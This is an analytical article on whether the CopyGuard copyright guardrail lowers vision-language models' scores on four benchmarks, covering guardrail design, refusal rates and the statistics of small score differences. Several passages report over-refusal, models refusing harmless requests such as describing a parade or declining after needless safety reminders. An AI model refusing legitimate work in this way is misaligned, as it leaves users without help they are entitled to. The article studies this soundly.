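# Does a copyright guardrail lower a vision-language model's benchmark scores? Testing for a safety tax

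## Guardrails, the four benchmarks and the meaning of "safety tax"

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, invoices, diagrams and scanned pages, some of which contain copyrighted text such as a chapter of a novel, a song lyric or a newspaper article. A model that copies out this text on request may infringe the copyright. One remedy is a guardrail, a component that a company adds around the model to check its inputs or outputs. A guardrail can warn, redirect or block without changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers.

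Suppose a company adds a copyright check of this kind to a model that its customers mostly use for other things, such as finding the year with the highest sales in a bar chart or solving a photographed exam question about an electric circuit. The company wants to know whether the model still does these tasks as well as before. The natural test is to run the model with and without the check on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare the scores.

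In *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their guardrail, CopyGuard, on four well-known benchmarks (MMMU, MMBench, MathVista and MM-Vet) and concluded that it does not affect a model's general performance. The strength of that conclusion depends a good deal on where the guardrail acts and which effects the four benchmarks can detect.

### Where a safety measure can act

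A safety measure can act at four places: the input, the prompt, the output or the model's weights. An input check examines the user's request and image before the model answers, and the system refuses a flagged request or sends it elsewhere. The system can also add a reminder to the prompt, for instance that the page in the image is under copyright and that a summary would be acceptable. An output filter checks the finished answer and can replace or block it. Only safety training changes the weights. Developers train the model further on harmful requests paired with suitable responses, until it refuses such requests without outside help.

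Real systems mix these approaches. While the model works on the original question, CopyGuard looks for protected text in the image and for a request to reproduce it. It adds a reminder only when it finds both. If it finds neither, the user gets the answer the bare model would have given.

One can work out on paper what follows from this. Call the share of questions on which a guardrail intervenes its trigger rate, *t*. On all other questions the system simply is the bare model, so the guardrail cannot change its accuracy there. On the flagged questions, let *a* be the accuracy of the bare model and *b* the accuracy of the guarded one. The guardrail then changes the whole score by

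*t* × (*b* − *a*)

and because *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, the change can never exceed *t* in either direction. Take 1,000 questions, five of which trigger the guardrail. The score can fall by half a point at most, and it falls that far only if the model would have answered all five correctly and the guardrail spoils every one. If somebody measures a drop of two points at that trigger rate, the guardrail can account for a quarter of it at best. The rest has some other source, such as a model that answers the same question differently on two runs.

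Safety training has no such bound, because it involves no flag. A model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training that makes it more likely to refuse questions about bombs also changes weights it uses to answer questions about bar charts. This may worsen its answers about bar charts, leave them unchanged or occasionally improve them. The effect has to be measured because the mechanism doesn't determine it.

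CopyGuard's reminder appears only on flagged requests, but a developer can also put a fixed reminder in front of every prompt. In that case *t* equals 1 in the formula above, and the bound is uninformative. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a fixed reminder as one of several defences. It prepends an instruction to answer responsibly and counts refusals on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with features that may look alarming. The reminder raised the refusal rate of the small model LLaVA-1.6-7B from 7.3% to 20.7%, but made little difference on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B (23.7% before, 22.1% after), so the effect depends a good deal on the model.

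The same goes for methods that leave the weights alone but adjust word probabilities while the model writes, like the one Liu, Xu and colleagues propose. The key distinction is therefore whether a measure acts on all questions or only on flagged ones. Training always acts on all of them, while the other measures do so only if they are designed that way.

### What the four benchmarks test

All four benchmarks date from 2023. The differences that matter for the company's purpose are in how each one turns a model's response into a score.

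*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) is a set of college-level problems that about 50 students helped collect from textbooks, quizzes and exams in 30 subjects, from accounting to music. One problem shows a table of prices and share counts for three stocks and asks for the return on a price-weighted index over the first period; the correct option is 4.17%. Most questions are multiple choice. A program searches the response for phrases that state an answer and compares what it finds with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so a refusal can be marked correct by chance.

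*MMMU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMMU, reports that language models can answer some MMMU questions without the images, using background knowledge or clues in the options. In the original MMMU paper, GPT-4 scored 33.8% on the test set from the text alone, compared with 23.9% for random choice. A safety measure that damaged a model's reading of images but left its knowledge intact would therefore lower its MMMU score less than one might expect.

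*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) has easier questions and much stricter scoring. It covers 20 abilities, such as locating objects, reading text and judging social relations, with at least 125 questions for each. A typical question shows some fruit and asks how many apples there are. The model answers each question as many times as there are options, with the options rotated one place each time, and gets credit only if it is right every time. In the paper's apple example, the model is right on three passes out of four, so it fails the question. A model guessing at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing a four-option question.

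The rule lowers good models' scores too. GPT-4V, the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could read images, scored 10.8 points lower on the full cycle than on a single pass. The rule can also widen the gap between models. The larger version of the open model LLaVA-1.5 led the smaller one by 2.1 points on single passes and by 4.7 points on full cycles. If a guardrail made a model's answers slightly less consistent, the effect would probably show first on MMBench.

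Many models answer multiple-choice questions with a sentence instead of a letter. For MMBench, a program first looks for the letter by simple matching. If that fails, GPT-4 decides which option the response means. GPT-4 agreed with human readers on 91.5% of about 420 such responses.

MathVista (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tests mathematical reasoning about pictures such as geometry figures, function plots, charts and puzzles. It combines 28 existing datasets with three new ones. One question shows a line graph and asks between which two years the line peaks. Nearly half of the questions offer no options and call for a number or a list. GPT-4 extracts the answer from every response, and a program compares it with the key. In a trial on 200 responses, GPT-4 extracted more than 99.5% correctly. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 91.5% on MMBench, which covers only responses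 that simple matching had failed on.

*MM-Vet* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a small benchmark of open-ended questions, most of which need several skills at once. One picture shows three children and a board, and the question is what the girl on the right will write. The model has to find the right child, read what she has written so far and work out the result. GPT-4 compares the model's written response with a reference answer and gives it a mark from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. If an equation has two solutions, a response with only one of them earns 0.5. The benchmark score is the average mark, expressed as a percentage.

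GPT-4's marking is decent but not perfectly repeatable. Its marks for the same response varied a little even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Yu and colleagues had it mark everything five times. The spread they report beside each model's total ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 points. On 138 responses that people could mark objectively, GPT-4 differed from the human marks by 0.04 on average, while a simple keyword search differed by 0.27.

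| Benchmark | Questions | Splits | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 11,550 | 150 development, 900 validation, 10,500 test | 94% multiple choice, 6% open |
| MMBench (version 1.1) | 3,217 | development and test in the ratio 4:6, or about 1,290 and 1,930 | all multiple choice |
| MathVista | 6,141 | 1,000 "testmini", 5,141 test | 55% multiple choice, 45% free-form |
| MM-Vet | 218, on 200 images | one set | all open-ended |

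Researchers often report scores on the smaller sets: MMMU's validation questions, MMBench's development questions and MathVista's testmini. These take less compute to run. The test answers for MMBench and MathVista are also private, so getting a test score means submitting the model's responses to the benchmark's creators.

In these papers, GPT-4V scored 55.7% on MMMU, 49.9% on MathVista, 67.7% on MM-Vet and 74.3% on MMBench. The leading models of 2026 score far higher, and researchers have since written harder successors, including MMMU-Pro and *MM-Vet v2* (2024). The old tests are still in use. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such benchmarks, presents MMMU as an expert-level exam, and *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) ranks MathVista among the most authoritative tests in its field. But the old tests are less suited to detecting a loss, because a model that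 finds nearly every question easy can lose some ability and still get them right.

### What counts as a tax

A safety tax is a loss of general capability that a safety measure causes. A lower score with the measure than without it is not enough to show a safety tax, because the difference could be due to chance.

The older term is "alignment tax". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT. They trained GPT-3 on human feedback to follow instructions, and its scores on several public language benchmarks fell. They called this drop an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing in some text of the kind used in GPT-3's original training. Other writers use the term more broadly, for everything extra that an aligned system requires, including time and computing power. "Safety tax" has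 the narrower meaning of lost capability.

A score can fall for two reasons. The model may reason worse, for example by misreading an axis or making arithmetic errors that it did not make before. Or it may be as capable as before but give no answer, because it refuses or a filter blocks its reply. The company in the example would want to know which had happened, because loosening an overly strict check fixes needless refusals but does not restore a skill that the model's weights have lost.

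The damage a guardrail can do depends on where it acts. An output filter can withhold or replace an answer, but it cannot make the model reason worse. A reminder can provoke a refusal, and it might also distract the model. Training can make the model refuse or reason worse on any question.

Liu, Duan and colleagues separated refusals from errors on MMBench for three commercial models. GPT-4V refused on 1.8% of passes, Google's Gemini-Pro-V on 1.6% and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max on 0.1%. About three quarters of the questions that GPT-4V refused involved recognising celebrities. When they counted every refused question as correct, GPT-4V rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, Gemini-Pro-V from 70.2% to 72.6%, and Qwen-VL-Max from 75.4% to 75.5%. Gemini-Pro-V gained more than its refusal rate, presumably because a single refusal anywhere in the cycle fails the whole question. The rescored figures are upper limits,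 since the models would surely have missed some of the refused questions.

The paper calls the effect insignificant, which seems fair for a rough ranking of models but less fair for a before-and-after comparison. Refusals may account for two points, which is too much to ignore when looking for a change of a few tenths of a point.

On MMMU, refusals are harder to see. Yue and colleagues examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed 3% of them to refusal. But their program picks a random option when a response to a multiple-choice question contains no answer, so some refusals are marked correct by luck. Suppose a model gets 80% of the validation questions right, and a guardrail blocks 2% of questions regardless of difficulty. If every blocked question counted as wrong, the score would drop by 1.6 points. Random picks are right about 22% of the time on that set, so the actual drop would be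 about 1.2 points. The score therefore understates the damage. A tester has to count refusals in the responses themselves, because the results record a blocked question as an ordinary right or wrong answer.

A reminder may also lower a model's score without reducing its ability. If the model wraps its answers in warnings and explanations, the scoring program may fail to find them. MMBench's figures give an idea of how much such failures can lower a score. On a single pass, the commercial model Qwen-VL-Plus scored 64.5% with simple matching alone, and 15 points higher when GPT-4 helped to interpret the same responses.

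Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, or oversensitivity in the terminology of Liu, Xu and colleagues. Their example is a model that refuses to describe an ordinary parade because it mistakes the scene for possible violence. Exam problems and bar charts rarely cause that mistake, so a model could keep its score on MMMU and MathVista while refusing a fifth of the harmless requests on MOSSBench. For a copyright guardrail, the comparable request would be to summarise a protected article or say who wrote it. Xu and colleagues consider both requests legitimate, and had to test them separately because the four benchmarks are not designed to cover them.

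## CopyGuard: twelve models tested with and without a copyright guardrail

A chatbot asked to translate the first paragraph of *To Kill a Mockingbird* into French may decline on copyright grounds. If the user instead uploads a picture of the page and asks for a French translation of "the paragraph in the image", the same model may translate it, even if the picture includes the publisher's copyright notice. Xu and colleagues open their paper with this pair of requests. They wanted to know how often models comply in the second case and whether a guardrail could prevent it.

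In *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, a separate team (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already found the same weakness in models that read only text. They pasted passages from books, news articles, film scripts and software documentation into prompts, and asked six models to repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate them. Most of the models rarely refused, even when a copyright notice came with the passage. The CopyGuard team kept the four tasks but put the passages in images.

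### The copyright dataset

The dataset starts from 250 works: excerpts from 100 books, 50 news articles from the BBC and CNN, the lyrics of 50 popular songs and 50 pieces of software documentation. Each text comes in five versions. One has no copyright notice, and the other four carry either the words "All rights reserved" or the work's own notice, in either the image or the prompt text. Each version is paired with four kinds of request, each worded ten ways, which gives 250 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 50,000 pairs of request and content.

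The four kinds of request are repetition of the whole text word for word, extraction of one sentence, paraphrase, and translation into French. Three experienced users wrote the first versions, and GPT-4 reworded them. Xu and colleagues treat all four kinds as potential infringement, but add that this isn't a strict legal analysis. Quoting a single sentence may well be lawful in many settings, so the team's rule that a model should decline extraction requests can be stricter than the law.

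The main measure is the refusal rate. GPT-4 classifies each response as a refusal or not, and its labels matched those of human readers 99% of the time in a sample of 300. Its instructions define refusal broadly, to include responses that are irrelevant or don't address the request directly. CopyGuard tries to steer the model towards a summary, so the refusal count presumably includes many summaries given to users who asked for a verbatim copy.

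Without a notice or a guardrail, Gemini-2.0 refused an average of 0.61% of requests across the four tasks, and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 2.51%. GPT-4o was by far the most cautious of the twelve models, refusing 61.66% on average, but it refused 95.36% of translation requests and only 7.84% of paraphrase requests. Copyright notices helped only a little. Including the work's own notice in the prompt raised GPT-4o's average to 72.64% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's to 3.52%.

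### How CopyGuard works

If a user instead asks for the text of the photographed page from *To Kill a Mockingbird* to be repeated verbatim, PaddleOCR, a program that recognises text in images, reads the page. CopyGuard then searches the text for phrases such as "Copyright", "©" or "All Rights Reserved". If it finds one, it treats the content as protected without further research.

If the photograph cuts off the copyright notice, CopyGuard identifies the source by searching the web for the recognised text through Serper, a service that returns Google results. It then passes the title and a snippet to a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with web access, which checks whether the work is still under copyright. The reply contains a 1 for a protected work or a 0 for one in the public domain, along with an expiry date and a legal source. Because CopyGuard looks up the status at the time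 of the request, it can handle new works and expired copyrights without retraining.

The guarded model itself runs a separate check on the user's request, in an extra call. The template for this call has a slot for the request's text but none for the image. The model decides whether the request is likely to infringe copyright and, if so, gives a reason and suggests an alternative, such as a summary of the key points. The template includes three worked examples, which mark a paraphrase and a French translation as infringing and a summary as acceptable.

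If the content is protected and the request is risky, CopyGuard sends the model a reminder that explains the reason for the warning, and the model answers again. In the paper's example, the final response describes how Jem broke his arm at the elbow. Without CopyGuard, the model might have copied out the passage.

CopyGuard checks the image and the request but never inspects the finished answer, so it is not a pure output filter. The model receives a reminder before it writes the response, and it can still copy the page if it doesn't follow that reminder.

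The checks run while the model works on the original question. Suppose a customer uploads a bar chart and asks which year had the highest sales. PaddleOCR reads the axis labels and finds no copyright notice, and the web search probably finds nothing relevant. The risk check should find nothing wrong with the question, so the customer gets the answer the model was already writing. According to Xu and colleagues, text recognition and search typically take less time than a call to the model, so a harmless request takes no longer than it would without CopyGuard. A risky request takes longer because it needs one more call.

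This design saves time but not money, because every request needs a second call to the model for the risk check, plus text recognition and often a web search, whether or not anything is wrong. The team acknowledges the added cost but gives no figure for it.

Xu and colleagues have also released their code, which lets an operator set CopyGuard either to warn the model about a risky request or to block the request. The paper describes only the warning, but the documentation doesn't specify which setting produced the published results. The setting would affect scores on an ordinary benchmark, because a model may still answer an exam question correctly after a needless warning but can't answer one that has been blocked.

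### Effect on refusals

CopyGuard greatly raised the average refusal rate of all twelve models. The table gives the percentages for five of them on content with no copyright notice, first without CopyGuard and then with it.

| Model | Repetition | Extraction | Paraphrase | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.65 → 100.00 | 52.78 → 83.30 | 7.84 → 36.54 | 95.36 → 87.32 | 61.66 → 76.79 |
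| Gemini-2.0 | 0.09 → 100.00 | 1.25 → 27.13 | 0.04 → 26.81 | 1.06 → 92.48 | 0.61 → 61.61 |
| Claude-3.7 | 21.86 → 100.00 | 0.03 → 25.50 | 2.03 → 44.16 | 2.79 → 84.98 | 6.68 → 63.66 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11.12 → 100.00 | 2.15 → 24.00 | 1.07 → 96.68 | 5.98 → 98.34 | 5.08 → 79.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.35 → 84.86 | 2.39 → 60.40 | 1.32 → 21.28 | 3.98 → 51.62 | 2.51 → 54.54 |

With the guardrail on, the averages range from 49.46% for the open model GLM-4v-9B to 79.76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The guardrail succeeds most clearly on repetition requests, where every model refused at least 82%. The results for single sentences and paraphrases are much weaker. Gemini-2.0 still complied with nearly three quarters of each kind of request, so the paper's description of CopyGuard as highly effective on extraction seems generous.

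The rise in refusals also gives a minimum for how often CopyGuard stepped in, because only flagged requests can add refusals. Gemini-2.0's refusals of repetition requests rose from 0.09% to 100%, so CopyGuard must have flagged practically all of them. Its refusals of extraction requests rose by about 26 points, so CopyGuard flagged at least about 26% of those, and possibly many more. When Gemini-2.0 didn't refuse, the risk check may have failed to flag a request for one sentence, or the model may have copied the sentence despite the reminder. The published results don't separate these two failures.

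Refusals rose with CopyGuard in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and task. The exception was GPT-4o on translation, where they fell from 95.36% to 87.32%. Xu and colleagues overlook this case when they write that CopyGuard increases refusals in all settings. The dataset has 2,500 translation requests without a notice, so if the team used them all, the fall is about 200 requests. Requests missed by the risk check could not explain it, because GPT-4o would have kept refusing those by itself. More likely, the reminder made GPT-4o more forthcoming. The model may have offered an interpretation of the passage, for example, instead of a flat refusal, and GPT-4 as judge may not have counted that as refusing.

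The refusal rates might also be lower for users who phrase their requests differently from those in the test. Two of the three examples in the risk check's template, the paraphrase and the French translation, match, word for word, requests the team used as seeds for its dataset, so many test requests were rewordings of CopyGuard's own examples. Even with this advantage, nine of the twelve models refused fewer than half of the paraphrase requests.

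### Legitimate requests

A guardrail that made a model refuse everything would do very well on the tests above. Xu and colleagues report that models fine-tuned for copyright awareness tend to do this, rejecting any material they see because they can't look up what is currently protected. So they also tested CopyGuard on two sets of requests that a model should fulfil.

The first set consists of the same kinds of request as before, such as repeating a text verbatim, but for content that isn't under copyright, so the check on copyright status has to prevent a false alarm. The second set consists of legitimate requests about protected content, to summarise it, comment on it, name its author or give some background, so the risk check has to let them through. Each set contained 80 interactions, and GPT-4 and human checkers found no refusals in either set.

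The paper reports this result for only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also refused nothing without CopyGuard. The result is encouraging because, with CopyGuard, the same model refused about 80% of the requests to copy protected text. The guardrail evidently distinguishes the two kinds of request, though a sample of 80 interactions is too small to rule out an occasional false refusal.

LLaVA-1.5-7B is also a fairly easy case because, without the guardrail, it refuses only about 5% of requests to copy protected text. GPT-4o is far more inclined to refuse, and a needless reminder might make it refuse something harmless. The guarded model does its own risk check, so the number of false alarms could also differ between models, and a result for one can't be assumed to hold for the other eleven. The caption of the results table also mentions a comparison with a fine-tuned model, but the table has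 no row for it, so this test provides no figure to support the claim that fine-tuning causes over-refusal.

### Scores on the four benchmarks

Xu and colleagues ran all twelve models on MMMU, MMBench, MathVista and MM-Vet, without and with CopyGuard. This test concerns ordinary use, in which customers rarely ask for protected text. Each cell below gives the score without CopyGuard and the score with it, both in percent, followed by the difference in points.

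| Model | MMMU | MMBench | MathVista | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.8, 58.5 (−0.3) | 76.7, 76.4 (−0.3) | 51.7, 51.9 (+0.2) | 74.1, 74.0 (−0.1) |
| GPT-4o | 68.3, 68.3 (0) | 82.7, 82.5 (−0.2) | 63.0, 63.0 (0) | 80.2, 80.0 (−0.2) |
| Gemini-2.0 | 71.9, 71.9 (0) | 81.9, 81.7 (−0.2) | 72.3, 72.2 (−0.1) | 80.5, 80.7 (+0.2) |
| Claude-3.7 | 74.3, 74.4 (+0.1) | 81.3, 81.1 (−0.2) | 67.0, 67.1 (+0.1) | 73.5, 73.4 (−0.1) |
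| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.1, 35.0 (−0.1) | 63.6, 63.6 (0) | 24.4, 24.5 (+0.1) | 30.3, 30.4 (+0.1) |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 35.6, 35.8 (+0.2) | 67.0, 66.9 (−0.1) | 25.9, 25.8 (−0.1) | 37.5, 37.7 (+0.2) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 35.4, 35.5 (+0.1) | 71.4, 71.3 (−0.1) | 34.5, 34.5 (0) | 47.6, 48.0 (+0.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.3, 52.3 (0) | 78.6, 78.8 (+0.2) | 61.5, 61.5 (0) | 61.0, 61.0 (0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.8, 57.7 (−0.1) | 82.9, 82.7 (−0.2) | 67.4, 67.6 (+0.2) | 66.3, 66.4 (+0.1) |
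| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 35.9, 36.0 (+0.1) | 64.0, 64.0 (0) | 35.3, 35.5 (+0.2) | 40.7, 40.9 (+0.2) |
| GLM-4v-9B | 46.6, 46.3 (−0.3) | 80.5, 80.3 (−0.2) | 45.9, 45.9 (0) | 57.2, 57.2 (0) |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 40.5, 40.2 (−0.3) | 78.7, 78.5 (−0.2) | 43.3, 43.6 (+0.3) | 49.3, 49.3 (0) |

The differences range from −0.3 to +0.4 points and average almost exactly zero. Of the 48 pairs of scores, 19 are lower with CopyGuard, 17 are higher and 12 are the same. On MMBench, nine models score lower and one scores higher, while scores on MathVista and MM-Vet show a slight upward tendency.

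Xu and colleagues conclude that CopyGuard has little impact on performance and improves scores in some cases, and they describe it as "preserving or even enhancing overall model performance". They also describe the small changes as changes in false positive rates, but the table reports scores for correct answers. A false positive is a harmless request that CopyGuard flags, and a score can stay the same even if CopyGuard wrongly flags some questions.

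The first half of their conclusion is plausible, particularly given CopyGuard's design. Few questions on these benchmarks ask a model to reproduce a long text. A photographed exam problem may come from a copyrighted textbook, but the question will be about something like the circuit in a diagram, and CopyGuard intervenes only when it detects both protected content and a risky request. False alarms seem most likely on questions that test reading. If an MMBench question shows a poster with a copyright notice and asks what is written on it, the risk check could mistake the question for a request to copy.

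CopyGuard only adds a copyright warning to flagged questions, and the warning has no obvious way of helping a model find the right answer. If a model scores higher with the guardrail, the improvement is much more likely to come from variation in the test itself than from the warning.

### Missing details

The table is in an appendix to the December 2025 preprint. Xu and colleagues left it out of the final version, published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. That version still claims that general performance is unaffected, but it names only MMMU, MMBench and MathVista and gives no scores for them.

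Neither version specifies which set of questions the team used from each benchmark. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) does name its sets, and its scores for the 7B model are close to those Xu and colleagues got for the same model without CopyGuard. The report gives 58.6 on the validation questions of MMMU (Xu and colleagues got 57.8), 68.2 on MathVista's testmini (67.4), 83.5 on the English test questions of MMBench (82.9) and 67.1 on MM-Vet (66.3). This suggests that the sets were the same but doesn't prove it.

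The remaining gap is oddly regular, at exactly 0.8 points on MMMU, MathVista and MM-Vet for both the 3B and the 7B model. Xu and colleagues don't explain it. The gap is twice as large as the biggest difference in their table, so two teams' scores for the same model on the same benchmark can apparently differ by more than CopyGuard seems to change them.

Xu and colleagues give one score per condition, with no error bars, and do not mention repeated runs. They also don't give the tests' decoding settings, which control how much randomness enters when a model picks its next word. The documentation for the public code includes commands for the copyright dataset but contains nothing about the four benchmarks.

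The most important omission is the trigger rate. Xu and colleagues don't report how many benchmark questions CopyGuard flagged, although the software makes that decision for every question and could easily have logged it. Since each model does its own risk check, there would be a separate count for each model on each benchmark.

Of the 48 pairs of scores in the table, 36 differ, but nobody can tell why without counts of how often CopyGuard was triggered. The differences could come from CopyGuard being triggered on some questions, from the models' answers varying between the two runs, or from GPT-4 scoring the same answers differently, as it is known to do on MM-Vet. A log of the triggers would help to separate these causes. If it showed ten triggers for a model on MMBench, for example, someone could read those ten answers and see how the reminder affected them.

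## Why a difference of 0.3 points can be noise

GPT-4o-mini's score on MMMU fell from 58.8% to 58.5% with CopyGuard switched on. Xu and colleagues published no results for individual questions, so nobody outside the team can check which ones the model newly got wrong. But a score like this can vary by well over 0.3 points even when nothing about the model has changed.

### From points to questions

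MMMU has 900 validation questions, so 0.3 points is about three questions. MathVista's testmini has 1,000 questions, so 0.1 points is one question. MMBench has roughly 1,290 development questions, so 0.2 points is two or three questions. MM-Vet has only 218 questions, each marked from 0 to 1, so 0.1 points is about a fifth of one question's mark. The largest change in the CopyGuard table, a gain of 0.4 points for LLaVA-NeXT-13B on MM-Vet, is smaller than the effect of one answer going from 0 to 1.

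Researchers usually report results on these sets, but Xu and colleagues don't name the ones they used, and some papers use only part of a set. *Learning to Look* (2026) uses 425 of the MMMU validation questions, and *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) uses 847.

The MMMU scores in the CopyGuard table can't all come from single runs on 900 questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong, each question is worth a ninth of a point, and a score rounded to one decimal can never end in .5. Three of the scores do (58.5, 35.5 and 40.5). Cutting off the extra decimals instead of rounding would allow .5 but rule out .9, which also occurs three times. The team may have used another set, averaged several runs or left out questions that failed to run. The calculations below assume 900 questions. On MMMU's test set of 10,500 questions, a difference of 0.3 points would be about 32 questions,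 which is much harder to dismiss as noise.

### The standard error of a score

The usual way to put an error bar on a benchmark score is to treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the method for language models. Another draw of 900 questions would have been slightly easier or harder, and the standard error is the typical size of the resulting error in the score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error is

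√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For GPT-4o-mini, *p* is 0.588, so *p* × (1 − *p*) is 0.242. Dividing by 900 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0164, or about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so here it runs from 55.6% to 62.0%.

The difference between two scores includes the error in each. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.64² + 1.64²), or about 2.3 points. A difference would then have to reach about 4.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The observed 0.3 points is about an eighth of one standard error.

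The table gives the same figures for GPT-4o-mini on all four benchmarks, assuming the smaller sets.

| Benchmark | Questions | Change with CopyGuard | Change in questions | Standard error of one score | Standard error of an unpaired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 900 | −0.3 | about 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| MMBench | about 1,290 | −0.3 | about 4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| MathVista | 1,000 | +0.2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
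| MM-Vet | 218 | −0.1 | a fifth of a mark | at most 3.0 | at most 4.2 |

The MM-Vet figures are upper limits because the formula assumes that answers are either right or wrong, and partial marks vary less.

Averaging over more benchmarks reduces the error only slowly. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) averages scores over 12 vision-language benchmarks, and each average still has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of questions.

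### Comparing question by question

The unpaired calculation overstates the uncertainty for CopyGuard, because the model answered the same questions in both conditions. If the 900 questions happen to be easy, both scores rise together and the difference stays the same. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the two results on each question.

Only the flips matter, meaning the questions that a model answers correctly in one condition and wrongly in the other. Suppose that with the guardrail it loses *L* questions it had got right and gains *G* that it had got wrong. The score changes by (*G* − *L*) / *n*. Miller's paired formula uses the variance of the differences on single questions, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, and for such scores it works out as

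√(*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)² / *n*) / *n*

When the net change is small, the standard error is close to √(*L* + *G*) / *n*, so it depends on the number of flips. That number can't be worked out from the two average scores. A net loss of three correct answers could come from three losses and no gains, or from 23 losses and 20 gains.

An exact test gives the probabilities. The statistician McNemar pointed out in 1947 that if a treatment makes no difference, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The p-value is then the chance that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to check whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it worse, which is much the same problem as testing a guardrail.

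Here is what the test gives for a fall of three questions out of 900, counting uneven results in either direction.

| Losses and gains | Flips | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 0.19 points | 0.25 |
| 8 and 5 | 13 | 0.40 points | 0.58 |
| 23 and 20 | 43 | 0.73 points | 0.76 |

Even three losses and no gains give a p-value of 0.25, because three coins land the same way up in two of their eight possible outcomes. Five flips in one direction give 0.0625, and six give 0.031. A difference on 900 questions must therefore be at least six questions, or 0.67 points, to be significant at the conventional 0.05 level in this test. None of the twelve MMMU differences in the table is larger than 0.3 points.

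The threshold is a little lower if the test checks only whether the guardrail does harm, as Kübler and colleagues' own tests do. Five losses without a gain are then enough, or 0.56 points. The threshold in points also drops with more questions. On MMBench's test set of about 1,930 questions, six losses are 0.31 points, so GPT-4o-mini's fall of 0.3 could just about reach the threshold if every flip was a loss.

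*The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (2026) compares two conditions on 2,378 test items with LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the twelve models in the CopyGuard table. The difference was −0.42 points, which was not statistically significant (95% interval from −1.64 to +0.84, p = 0.55). *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) reports a larger difference, an improvement of 2.3 points over the strongest comparable model, which was significant but not by a wide margin (McNemar's test, p = 0.0265).

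With enough questions, a 0.3-point drop can be distinguished from noise. Kübler and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,282 text questions, before and after reducing the numerical precision of part of its computation. The score fell by 0.29 points, with a p-value of 0.025 when they pooled all the questions. About 850 answers changed between right and wrong, and roughly 60 more became wrong than became right. On 900 questions, a drop of the same size would be a net loss of two or three answers, which no test could distinguish from chance.

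Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of three points between two models 80% of the time, if their scores are moderately correlated. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.3 points would take about 97,000 questions. A model and its guarded version should agree far more often than two different models do, so fewer questions would be needed, but still far more than 900.

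### Prediction noise and question-sampling noise

The guardrail doesn't act on most questions, so a flip needs an explanation. The model may have answered differently the second time by chance, because language models normally choose each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from question-sampling noise, which he calls data noise. The two add up:

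total variance = variance of expected scores across questions + average variance of repeated answers to one question

The first term is question-sampling noise. Some questions are harder than others, so a different selection would have given a different average, even if the model always gave the same answer to a given question. The second term is prediction noise, which a tester can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the results.

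Miller considers a benchmark where a model's chance of getting a question right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The question-sampling variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, so two thirds of the total comes from randomness in the model's answers. Asking every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

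Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models and found that prediction noise was larger in paired comparisons on most benchmarks. In his example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of two models can detect with one answer per question is about 11 points. Either pairing the comparison or averaging over several answers per question lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

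The CopyGuard comparison is a special case because, on unflagged questions, the guarded system is the same model as the bare one. Wang shows that when a model is compared with itself, the question-sampling term cancels out of the variance of the difference, because each question is equally hard for both runs. The remaining variance is twice the prediction variance of a single run.

Many answers can flip between runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues ran a small Llama model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.3, which they had chosen because it flipped about 20% of the answers each time. At that rate, 180 of 900 answers would flip, and the difference in score between two runs of an unchanged model would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

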